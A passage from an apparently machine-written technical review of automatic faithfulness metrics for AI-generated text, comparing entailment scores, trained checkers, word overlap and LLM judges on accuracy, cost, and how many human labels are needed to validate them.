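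Errors have become less common too, though not steadily. In the older FRANK data, the lowest error rate for any summarizer was 24%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes hallucination rates from October 2026 of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. These rates seem to come from an automatic checker, so some of the newer models' apparent errors may be paraphrases that it failed to recognize.

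Rare errors also lower the maximum possible correlation between a score and yes/no labels. In RAGTruth, a collection of text that language models wrote from supplied documents, 7.8% of claims are unsupported, so a score without ties can have a Spearman correlation of at most 0.46 with the labels.

### Older and newer summarizers

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) provided the first systematic evidence that agreement depends on the age of the summarizer. It combined nine labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the type of system that wrote them. The oldest group includes pointer-generator networks from 2017, and the newest contains BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table gives balanced accuracy.

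| Metric | CNN and Daily Mail, oldest | CNN and Daily Mail, newest | BBC, oldest | BBC, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, highest score per sentence | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, yes/no verdict | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |

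On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the plain entailment score fell 13 points and QAFactEval fell almost 19. Tang and colleagues attribute this to older systems making obvious errors, such as repetition, that are easier to detect. The BBC summaries show no such fall, but the plain entailment score could not have fallen much there, since it was barely better than guessing even on the oldest summaries.

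The ranking of the metrics on the newest summaries is unreliable. A nearly identical set of CNN and Daily Mail summaries contains only 57 unfaithful ones, so chance alone could raise or lower a metric's balanced accuracy by about 6 points. The ranking also depends on the cut-off. The figures in the table use a separate cut-off for each dataset, chosen with human labels. With a single cut-off for all the newest summaries, trained SummaC fell from 70.3 to 61.0, while QuestEval rose from 63.7 to 70.2.

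By 2026, these "newest" systems were about six years old. The benchmark also has no results for word overlap. Tang and colleagues left out ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore, citing earlier work in which these scores correlated poorly with human judgment.

### Summaries of clinical trials

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) reports one of the few tests on text from recent models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 200 clinical trials separately for doctors, patients and insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. A small NLI model compared every summary sentence with the whole trial record. Williams calculated the average entailment and contradiction probabilities, and the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

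One annotator rated 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six dimensions, including factual accuracy, unsupported claims and coverage of the trial's outcomes. Average entailment had the highest correlation with the combined rating (Spearman 0.304, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.53, p = 0.030).

That p-value is appropriate for a single test chosen in advance. Comparing three NLI scores with six dimensions gives 18 correlations, and the combined rating adds three more. If the three combined correlations were independent and due to chance, at least one would have a p-value of 0.030 or lower about 9% of the time. If Williams chose average entailment before seeing the results, the original p-value would be valid, but the interval would still include correlations too weak to be useful.

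The combined rating also mixes faithfulness with completeness. The dimension closest to faithfulness is unsupported claims, where the models did worst, averaging 1.55 out of 3. Ratings on this dimension had a correlation of −0.058 with average entailment. With 51 summaries, the 95% interval is about −0.33 to 0.22, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

Entailment scores can in principle detect a plausible claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts, because the correct label for such a claim is neutral. Williams says they cannot, but the failure more likely comes from this setup. The NLI model was small, and structured trial records look very different from the sentence pairs in standard NLI data. The average entailment probability was only 0.16 for two of the three language models and 0.25 for the third, so the NLI model apparently gave low scores even to correct sentences. Averaging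 over a whole summary would also hide a single invented claim.

The strongest individual correlation was between average contradiction and selective reporting, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.66. A high rating for selective reporting means the reporting was balanced. Unless Williams reversed the sign, summaries with more apparent contradictions were therefore rated as more balanced, the opposite of what we would expect.

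The study then used the same NLI scores to test whether adding research abstracts to the prompt made summaries more faithful. Average entailment rose by 0.0125 across 1,800 pairs of summaries, a highly statistically significant increase. But the scores had a near-zero correlation with unsupported claims, so the increase doesn't show that the new summaries contained fewer of them.

### Partial support

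A source often supports only part of a statement. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the cited web page confirms that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia, but not that it lies off the coast of Tasmania. Their study of citations uses 12,681 pairs, each consisting of a statement from an AI search engine and a page cited for it. Annotators had judged that the page fully supported the statement in 52% of pairs, partially in 11% and not at all in 36%.

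The researchers cut the long pages into passages of up to 150 words. The table shows AUC, multiplied by 100, for each pair of support levels.

| Metric | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, highest score per sentence | 78.4 | 73.0 | 58.1 |
| SummaC, trained version | 85.3 | 78.7 | 62.6 |
| AlignScore | 91.0 | 81.4 | 70.5 |
| BERTScore precision | 91.9 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
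| AutoAIS (NLI model with 11 billion parameters) | 92.7 | 82.3 | 74.2 |

Telling full support from no support is probably easy because many of the unsupportive passages are about a different topic. This would explain why BERTScore, which measures similarity, did almost as well as the best NLI model. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, a partially supported statement is unfaithful, so the middle column is the more relevant test of whether a metric can find errors in mostly accurate text. AutoAIS did best on that comparison, but it would still rank a partially supported statement above a fully supported one about 18% of the time.

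The size and training of the NLI model again made a large difference. SummaC's highest-score version had a Spearman correlation of 0.143 with the three support levels, about a third of AutoAIS's. The study did not include a simple word-overlap score.

### Combining several weak scores

Word overlap may add useful information to other scores even when it does poorly alone. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) trained a model to predict human ratings from several scores, including ROUGE, BERTScore, exact matches, an LLM judge and graph scores, which compare the entities and relationships in two texts. The outputs came from Llama 3.1-8B, a small Meta model, and each task had 100 human judgments.

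| Task | Best single score | Combined score | Weight of ROUGE | Weight of LLM judge | Weight of graph scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 | 30% | 17% | 31% |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 | 17% | 19% | 37% |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 | 30% | 15% | 24% |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.578 | 0.581 | 11% | 26% | 43% |

The combined score had a higher correlation than the best single score on every task, but the gain was large only for long answers. Malin and colleagues measured the combined scores on a separate test set, which must have been small. If it contained 20 of the 100 judgments, the 95% interval for the long-answer correlation of 0.795 would be roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so even this gain could be due to chance.

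The weights don't show how useful each score is. Graph scores have the largest weight on three tasks, yet no graph score has a correlation above 0.26 on its own. For questions and answers, there were 12 graph scores and three versions of ROUGE, so the graph scores had more chances to fit random patterns.

Most of the scores also compared outputs with reference answers instead of a source. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) found that text similarity explained less than 2% of the variation in human ratings of ten recent models. Their study has the same limitation, because its 47 raters compared each response with an expert's answer, not a source.

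### How much better are trained checkers?

Trained checkers often start from the same kind of model as an entailment score, but learn from examples designed for checking faithfulness. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to create 14,000 such examples. In one method, GPT-4 takes each fact in a claim and writes two sentences that support it only when combined. It then writes a document containing both. Leaving out one of these sentences produces a second document that no longer supports the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to check every fact and combine information from different sentences, which ordinary NLI data rarely require. The training set also included 21,000 examples from ANLI.

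The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, now a standard benchmark for these checkers. It originally combined ten datasets containing about 13,000 test claims, including the newest AggreFact summaries, dialogue summaries, search-engine answers and claims from Wikipedia. The table omits RAGTruth, which was added later, so that the 2024 results and the 2026 results from Hobbs and Hinson cover the same ten datasets. The cost figure for Jev is from *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026).

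| Method | Year of result | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI (plain NLI) | 2024 | 61.4 | $0.02 |
| SummaC, trained version | 2024 | 62.1 | $0.07 |
| SummaC, highest score per sentence | 2024 | 67.9 | $0.07 |
| AlignScore | 2024 | 70.4 | $0.02 |
| MiniCheck | 2024 | 74.7 | $0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 | $8.23 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 2026 | 77.9 | $0.05 |
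| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4 | – |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7 | – |

Flan-T5 and MiniCheck are the cleanest comparison, because the best version of MiniCheck is the same 770-million-parameter model trained on different data. MiniCheck scored 13 points higher. Both cost the same, so a plain entailment score is no cheaper than a trained checker of the same size.

Part of the gap between the 2024 methods comes from the cut-off. *MiniCheck* used the midpoint of each score's range instead of choosing a cut-off with human labels. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, SummaC's highest-score version got 51.1 with the midpoint, but 64.0 on nearly the same summaries when Tang and colleagues chose the cut-off with labels. However, choosing cut-offs separately for each dataset did not change the overall findings in *MiniCheck*.

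Jev and nimble-v4-max are "decision models", which answer a question with a probability rather than text. GauntletScore, a commercial product, asks two such models, and usually a large language model too, about each part of a claim. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it, report that it averaged 79.5 on all 11 datasets, with a 95% interval of 78.5 to 80.5. That is indistinguishable from nimble-v4-max's average of 79.45.

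Newer checkers have improved more on BBC summaries than on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. On BBC summaries, the six published systems with the highest averages scored between 75.5 and 78.6, while trained SummaC got 54.5 in 2024. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the same six scored between 63.9 and 67.8, about the same as trained SummaC's 65.2. GauntletScore reached 76.5 there by checking summaries one sentence at a time, though it still missed 24 of the 57 unfaithful ones.

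All of these results test new checkers on older text, since the claims in LLM-AggreFact date from 2024 or earlier. The test labels are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training. MiniCheck and AlignScore had weaknesses too, such as giving higher scores to summaries with meaningless filler.

### Language models as judges

The strongest language models are not clearly more accurate than much cheaper checkers on this benchmark. Do Rosario and Atef gave Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims, 45 from each of the 11 datasets. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3 and Astra's was 73.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jev cost about 5 cents per 1,000 claims, and Astra cost $8.93.

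But they made different errors. Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra. Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, so their balanced accuracies were nearly equal. Astra was the better judge for someone who wants to stop unfaithful text from reaching readers.

The test may also understate what Astra can do. The prompt asked for a one-word verdict and told the model not to show reasoning. At the lower of two effort settings, Astra used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. The higher setting raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points, but Do Rosario and Atef did not try a prompt that encouraged reasoning.

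Sending only Jev's least certain verdicts to Astra gave a balanced accuracy of 74.1 at $2.92 per 1,000 claims. Sending the same share of claims at random worked equally well, so Jev's uncertainty did not help to choose which claims Astra should check.

Hobbs and Hinson found a similar difference in errors on a larger sample of 2,992 claims. Their two decision models caught about 67% of unsupported claims and accepted 89% of supported ones. An unnamed large language model caught 80% of unsupported claims and accepted 80% of supported ones. Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore caught 91% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 15% of supported ones. Supported claims are so much more common in that dataset that about two thirds of the claims it rejected were supported.

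A language model used as a judge can reward copying, as simpler scores do. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret excerpts from interviews with teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, judged the interpretations. One speaker exclaimed, "oh my god, that's a lot", and a model described the speaker as astonished. Human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it a faithfulness score equivalent to 2 because the excerpt didn't state that the speaker was astonished. Claude gave 5 to another response that repeated the topic of an excerpt without conveying its meaning, while the human raters gave it 2.22.

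These were the cases with the largest disagreements among 60 human-rated responses, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. The humans also rated nuance and coherence, not just faithfulness. Still, these cases are a reason not to treat a judge's verdict as the truth when testing a score that takes less compute. The hotel study gives a second reason, since one language model marked errors in almost every advertisement and another in almost none.

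### Comparisons that leave out word overlap

Few recent comparisons show how much replacing word overlap with a newer checker would improve accuracy. The four described here don't include an overlap score. Hobbs and Hinson compare their product with other recent checkers, and Do Rosario and Atef compare a decision model with a language model. *InFi-Check* (2026) lists four specialized checkers as baselines, all trained for the task. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, compares five ways of detecting wrong answers in systems that search for documents before responding.

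Plain NLI models have been tested more often, as in *MiniCheck* and the citation study, but those tests date from 2024. The best direct comparison between coverage and a language model is still the 2023 question-answering study, where coverage came close to GPT-4. The models that wrote and judged the answers in that study are now several generations old.

Filling this gap would take little work, because LLM-AggreFact already has human labels for 29,320 claims and an ordinary computer could calculate coverage for all of them in minutes. The results would show on which of the 11 datasets counting words does nearly as well as a trained checker. Testing how well coverage performs on text from 2026 models would still require new human labels.

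### Do falling prices remove the case for word overlap?

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If that applied to judging faithfulness, verdicts as accurate as GPT-6 Astra's would cost about 69 cents per 1,000 claims after one year and 5 cents after two.

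The price of the strongest judge has not fallen, because developers keep replacing it with a more capable one. GPT-4 cost $8.23 per 1,000 claims in the 2024 tests, and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 in 2026. But accuracy at GPT-4's level has become cheaper. Jev is slightly more accurate than GPT-4 and costs 5 cents per 1,000 claims, roughly a 170-fold reduction in two and a half years, or nearly eightfold a year. MiniCheck had already come close to GPT-4's accuracy for 2 cents in 2024, so users can save money with a specialized model without waiting for prices to fall.

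Checking a whole summary costs more than checking one claim, because most summaries contain several. If a typical summary has three sentences and each counts as one claim, checking 1,000 summaries costs about 6 cents with MiniCheck, 14 cents with Jev and $27 with GPT-6 Astra. The crowd workers in the 2021 study of rating methods cost $750 per 1,000 summaries. For an evaluation of a few thousand texts, price is no longer a good reason to choose word overlap over a trained checker.

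At a million summaries a day, Jev would cost about $140 a day and GPT-6 Astra about $27,000, while word overlap would cost almost nothing. Another option is a group of small models, such as Hobbs and Hinson's RAIM, which combines ten freely downloadable judges. On eight faithfulness benchmarks, RAIM was about 2.9 points less accurate than a leading language model, at about 1/64 of the price.

Word overlap would also keep some advantages even if newer checkers became cheaper. It gives the same result every time, even years later, so it is suitable for tracking changes between versions of a model. A company that sells access to a checker can change or withdraw it. Hobbs and Hinson fixed the versions of the models in their test but warn that it may still be impossible to repeat the test exactly. Overlap also runs on the user's own computer, so confidential documents such as patient notes don't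 have to leave it.

A downloaded checker such as MiniCheck offers much of the same repeatability and privacy, but it is slower and usually needs a graphics processor for large jobs.

Coverage scores are more transparent than trained models. Anyone can see which words lowered a coverage score and look for them in the source, while *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its models don't reveal how they reach a verdict. Newer checkers are designed to give reasons. *ThinknCheck* (2026), for example, trains a small model to write a short explanation before answering yes or no. Such an explanation can be more useful than a list of missing words, most of which may be harmless paraphrases, but the explanation can be wrong.

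## When is a cheap score good enough to use?

Schmidtová and colleagues argue that simple scores such as word overlap are worth measuring and reporting "in the absence of other evaluation metrics". In the published version of their hotel study, they also warn against relying on these scores alone to claim state-of-the-art results. They recommend using the scores alongside other methods, especially for companies that have to check large amounts of text on a new task without spending much.

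Taken literally, that condition rarely holds now, because anyone can download a trained checker and run it for a few cents. But the checker may not have been tested on the task in question, and on the hotel texts, correlations for different versions of the same checker ranged from 0.28 to 0.58. A sensible reading is to report word overlap until someone has shown that a better metric works on the task, and then to report both. The hotel study treats neither kind of score as sufficient and concludes that current methods are not good enough for automated quality assurance.

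*TRUE* recommends large NLI models and question-answering metrics whenever faithfulness is a priority, preferably in combination. Averaging the scores of its three best metrics gave an average AUC of 86.0, compared with 81.5 for the best single metric. On the dialogue dataset BEGIN, however, word F1 did as well as the combination (86.4 and 86.2). A strong trained metric is therefore the better default, but on some tasks it does no better than counting shared words, and only human labels can show which tasks those are. Moramarco and colleagues similarly argue that researchers working on medical notes need human evaluation to establish what the metrics should agree with, even where it costs too much for routine use.

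### Finding outputs for people to review

The least demanding use of a score is to decide which outputs a person should read first. Suppose a tenth of a system's outputs are unfaithful and the score has an AUC of 0.8. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful outputs are each normally distributed with the same spread, the lowest-scoring fifth contains about 57% of the unfaithful outputs. Reviewers who read only that fifth would find nearly three times as many errors as they would in a random fifth. With an AUC of 0.6, they would find 30% of the errors, still more than the 20% expected from a random fifth.

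Reviewers who use scores to decide what to check first don't need a cut-off, because they can start with the lowest score and stop when they run out of time. A false alarm takes them only a few minutes to check. The evidence supports using both coverage and entailment scores this way, provided that someone has measured the AUC on the same kind of text.

Scores miss some kinds of errors systematically. Coverage, for example, gives high scores to outputs that swap two names or drop a "not", so reviewers who read only low-scoring outputs will miss these mistakes. They should also read a small random sample of the high-scoring ones.

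### Accepting or rejecting single outputs

Using a score alone to choose which outputs to publish is much harder. Under the same assumptions, a cut-off that rejects 90% of the unfaithful outputs would also reject 54% of the faithful ones, and about 2% of the accepted outputs would still be unfaithful. With an AUC of 0.9, rejecting 90% of the unfaithful outputs would mean rejecting 30% of the faithful ones.

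Rejecting good outputs is more acceptable when they are easy to replace. Each hotel needs only about ten highlights and a language model can easily write more, so the company could throw away half of the good ones. A hospital needs a summary for each patient, so it has to replace any it rejects.

The hotel study found no evidence that coverage or entailment detects the most harmful errors, so neither score should be the only check where a single false statement could do harm. Missed errors matter less in filtering training data, which *TRUE* suggests as an application, because no reader depends on any one example.

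### Choosing among candidates

A score used to choose the best of several outputs for the same source has to rank those outputs correctly. A high correlation across a mixed collection doesn't show that it can. In the early news studies, selecting summaries with the better entailment models produced faithful ones more often than selecting at random, but many of the selected summaries were still unfaithful. This is enough to justify using an entailment score to break ties between otherwise good candidates.

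Selecting by coverage tends to favor the candidate that copies most. That may be harmless for short answers to questions, but an advertisement that repeats the hotel's description is of little use. Having more candidates also increases the risk that one contains an error the score misses.

### Comparing systems and tracking changes

When researchers compare two systems, they average the scores over many outputs, which reduces random noise but not bias. Suppose system A rephrases its sources and is faithful 95% of the time, with an average coverage of 0.70. System B copies more and is faithful 90% of the time, with an average coverage of 0.85. Coverage ranks B first even though A is more faithful, and scoring more outputs would make that ranking look more certain without correcting it.

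Gao, Sicilia and Shi measured how misleading this certainty can be. They used GEMBA, a translation metric based on a language model, to estimate the difference in quality between pairs of systems. The 95% intervals for these estimates were very narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

Human ratings have the opposite weakness, because they are right on average, by definition, but the average of a small sample can be far off. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* found that translation metrics can predict the better system more often than people do when there are few human judgments or the two systems are close in quality. In such cases the human result may be little better than chance, so a metric can beat it and still be unreliable.

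Researchers who use a metric to compare systems should at least run it on every available output. Deutsch and colleagues compared scoring 100 labelled articles with scoring all 11,490 articles in the CNN and Daily Mail test set. Using the larger set reduced the variance of the systems' average scores by about 99%. It also narrowed the confidence intervals for the metrics' correlations with human judgment, on average by 51% on SummEval and 16% on another dataset. A metric's score is reasonable evidence when the difference between systems is large and they rephrase to a similar extent. Otherwise the comparison needs human labels for both systems.

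Tracking one system over time is easier, because a constant bias cancels out when comparing versions. If coverage varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 0.2, a developer can detect a change of about 0.02 by averaging 1,000 outputs per version. With 200 human labels per version and a system that is faithful 70% of the time, the change would have to be about 9 percentage points to be detectable. Each version should be scored on the same sources, since different sources could also change the score.

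A change in coverage is a good reason to read some outputs, but it isn't evidence that quality has fallen, because it may only reflect a different way of writing. The case for using coverage this way rests on this reasoning, since published tests mostly compare scores with human labels at a single point in time.

### Using a score as a training target

Training a model to maximize an automatic score is the least supported use. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) describes how developers in DUC, a series of summarization contests in the 2000s, tuned their systems for ROUGE. The systems' scores eventually matched those of human-written summaries, but human judges saw hardly any improvement.

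In a set of 1,455 different answers to search questions, about three quarters of those that human judges marked correct scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L when compared with a reference answer. One defined onomatopoeia correctly but scored 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference. A developer could raise ROUGE a great deal by rewording such answers to match the references, without making any of them more correct. Similarly, copying more of the source raises coverage and density, and adding filler raises some trained metrics. Anyone who trains on a score therefore needs a different measure, preferably human labels, to find out whether the model has improved.

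### Validating a score on a new task

The following procedure would show whether a score is good enough for a particular use:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from the actual task. Choose the version of the score in advance, or choose it on one half of the sample and test it on the other. Otherwise the best of many versions will look better than it is, as probably happened in the hotel study.
2. Have several people label each output, and ask them exactly what the score is supposed to predict. According to *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, metrics generally agree better with annotators who compare summaries with a reference, and can have negative correlations with those who don't.
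3. Report the correlation with its interval, and the AUC after dividing the outputs into faithful and unfaithful.
4. Calculate the same figures for output length and density. In the study of medical notes, the number of sentences alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the time doctors needed to correct a note, so a metric with a lower correlation would be less useful than counting sentences.
5. Repeat the calculation within each system. Chaganty and colleagues found that the correlation for word-based metrics varied considerably between systems and was higher for those that copied more.
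6. Test contradictions separately.
7. Repeat the whole procedure when the generator changes.

Contradictions need their own test because a random sample contains few of them. Workers marked incorrect facts in about 7% of the newer hotel highlights, so a sample of 100 would include only about seven. A developer can create more by changing a number, swapping two names or deleting a "not" in each of 50 faithful outputs, then count how often the score falls. Artificial errors may be easier to detect than real ones, but a score that misses them will probably miss real ones too.

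The quality of the labels matters as much as their number. After disappointing results with crowd workers, Schmidtová and colleagues suggest labelling fewer outputs with more annotators each, or hiring only people who have passed several qualification tests. Chaganty and colleagues had annotators highlight the passage that supported their verdict, which substantially improved the labels at no extra cost. In early trials, annotators often approved a passage because it answered the question, even though it had nothing to do with the system's answer. Asking them to double-check their choice solved this.

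### How many labels are enough?

With few labels, a good score and a useless one can be hard to tell apart. The interval for a Spearman correlation follows from the formula given earlier. For AUC, a common approximation is the Hanley–McNeil formula, which *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute lung failure, used to check that its sample was large enough:

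variance = (A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) ÷ (n₁ × n₀)

Here A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of unfaithful outputs, n₀ is the number of faithful ones, Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). The 95% interval is A ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

To accept or reject single outputs, a user also needs to know the share P of unfaithful outputs that a cut-off catches. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives the standard error of that share as √(P(1 − P) ÷ n), where n is the number of unfaithful outputs. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for some typical results.

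| Labelled outputs | Spearman of 0.63 | Spearman of 0.30 | AUC of 0.8, half unfaithful | AUC of 0.8, a tenth unfaithful | 70% of errors caught, a tenth unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.02 to 0.54 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.56 to 1 | 30% to 100% |
| 100 | 0.48 to 0.74 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 42% to 98% |
| 200 | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 50% to 90% |

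With fifty labels, you can tell that a score with a correlation of 0.63 is better than nothing, but not whether it is moderately or very good. A hundred labels would clearly separate the hotel study's two coverage correlations, 0.63 and 0.17. Even 200 couldn't reliably separate two scores whose correlations differ by a few hundredths, unless the scores agree closely with each other.

When errors are rare, the number of unfaithful outputs limits how precisely a score can be evaluated. If a tenth of the outputs are unfaithful, 200 labels measure AUC about as precisely as 50 labels would if half were unfaithful. The 200 labelled outputs would include only about 20 unfaithful ones, so the share of them that a cut-off catches remains very uncertain. Anyone planning to accept or reject outputs automatically will usually need more than 200 labels.

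The cost of human judgments is modest. Crowd workers in the 2021 study of rating methods received 25 cents per judgment, and at that rate five judgments on each of 200 outputs would cost $250. Expert labels cost more, but most tasks need this many labels only when the generator changes.

### How a weak score can still save labels

A score too weak to replace human labels can still reduce how many are needed to estimate how often a system is faithful. The combined estimate described earlier does this by using the metric's scores on many outputs to correct the human average from a small sample. Chaganty and colleagues applied this method to generated text in 2018. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) later extended it to many other statistics, with confidence intervals that remain valid even when the predictions are inaccurate.

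The rule that this saves a share r² of the labels, where r is the Pearson correlation between the metric and the human labels, follows in four steps:

1. With a very large number of unlabelled outputs, the metric's overall average is practically known, so the only uncertainty comes from the n labelled outputs.
2. The estimate subtracts λ times the metric score from each human label, where λ is the weight given to the metric. If σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the human labels and metric scores, the variance of the estimate is (σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_F + λ²σ_F²) ÷ n.
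3. This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y ÷ σ_F.
4. With that λ, the variance is σ_Y²(1 − r²) ÷ n, compared with σ_Y² ÷ n for human labels alone.

The variance is therefore multiplied by 1 − r², so the same precision requires fewer labels, by a fraction r². The table shows the effect for a system that is faithful 70% of the time.

| Pearson correlation | Labels saved | Margin of error with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
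| 0 | 0% | ±6.4 points |
| 0.17 | 3% | ±6.3 points |
| 0.30 | 9% | ±6.1 points |
| 0.63 | 40% | ±4.9 points |

Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of about 0.71. The reduction depends heavily on the texts. With the hotel correlations of 0.63 and 0.17, the same coverage score would reduce the number of labels by about 40% on one set of advertisements and hardly at all on the other. These reductions are approximate because the hotel figures are Spearman correlations.

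### What limits the saving in practice?

Savings in real evaluations have been modest. Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers and found that the combined method cut costs by 7% to 13%, which corresponds to correlations between 0.26 and 0.36. Their metrics compared outputs with references, and their human judges rated language quality and correctness, so a good faithfulness score could save more.

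Disagreement between annotators accounted for much of the limit on how many labels a metric could save. Let g be the variance due to this disagreement divided by the true variance between outputs. Even a perfect metric can save at most 1 ÷ (1 + g) of the labels. For ratings of overall quality, g was 1.00, so the maximum was 50%. When annotators corrected the summary instead, and the amount of editing was the measure, g fell to 0.36 and the maximum rose to 74%. But a correction cost about 40 cents, compared with 15 cents for a rating.

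Noise also affects the hotel saving of 40%, because the correlation of 0.63 was with the average verdict of about 20 people. If the hotel annotators agreed only as well as the crowd workers who rated BBC summaries (0.22), using three annotators per text would lower the correlation to about 0.46 and the saving to 21%.

The metric also has to score many outputs that nobody has labelled, because it can't reduce the variance without them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the variance is multiplied by exactly 1 − r² × N ÷ (n + N), where r is the metric's correlation with the labels, n is the number of labelled outputs and N is the number of unlabelled ones. At a correlation of 0.63 and with 200 labels, 2,000 unlabelled outputs reduce the variance by 36%, but 200 reduce it by only 20%.

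Even an accurate checker gives a smaller saving when unsupported claims are rare. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the correlation for yes/no verdicts from the checker's error rates and the share of faithful outputs. GauntletScore's error rates on RAGTruth, where few claims are unsupported, imply a correlation of 0.50 and a saving of 25%. If half of the claims were unsupported, the same error rates would give a saving of 58%.

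In a comparison of two systems, the saving depends on the correlation between score differences, which can be much lower or higher than the correlation for single outputs. Both systems should process the same sources. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found in six translation datasets that using different sources for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

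### When combining makes the estimate worse

The formula for the saving assumes that the researcher knows the best weight for the metric. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same small set of labels, and errors in that estimate add noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows when this noise outweighs the benefit. For normally distributed data and a very large number of unlabelled outputs, the combined estimate is better than human labels alone only if the correlation is above 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. A correlation of 0.30 therefore requires at least 14 labels, and one of 0.17 requires at least 37.

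Using the same labels for the weight and the estimate also makes the confidence interval too narrow. In one test on protein data with 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals based on the labels alone. Cross-fitting corrects this. The researcher splits the labels into halves, calculates a weight from each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. This raises the minimum to 28 labels for a correlation of 0.30 and 74 for 0.17. With 100 or more labels, a weak score is therefore unlikely to do harm, but one with a correlation of 0.17 will hardly help.

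Labelled outputs can be used to correct the scores only if they are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. If a company labelled 200 outputs from last year's model and scored thousands from this year's, the correction could be wrong by any amount, because the new model may rephrase more or make different errors. The company couldn't detect this from the old labels, so it needs to label a new random sample for each new model.
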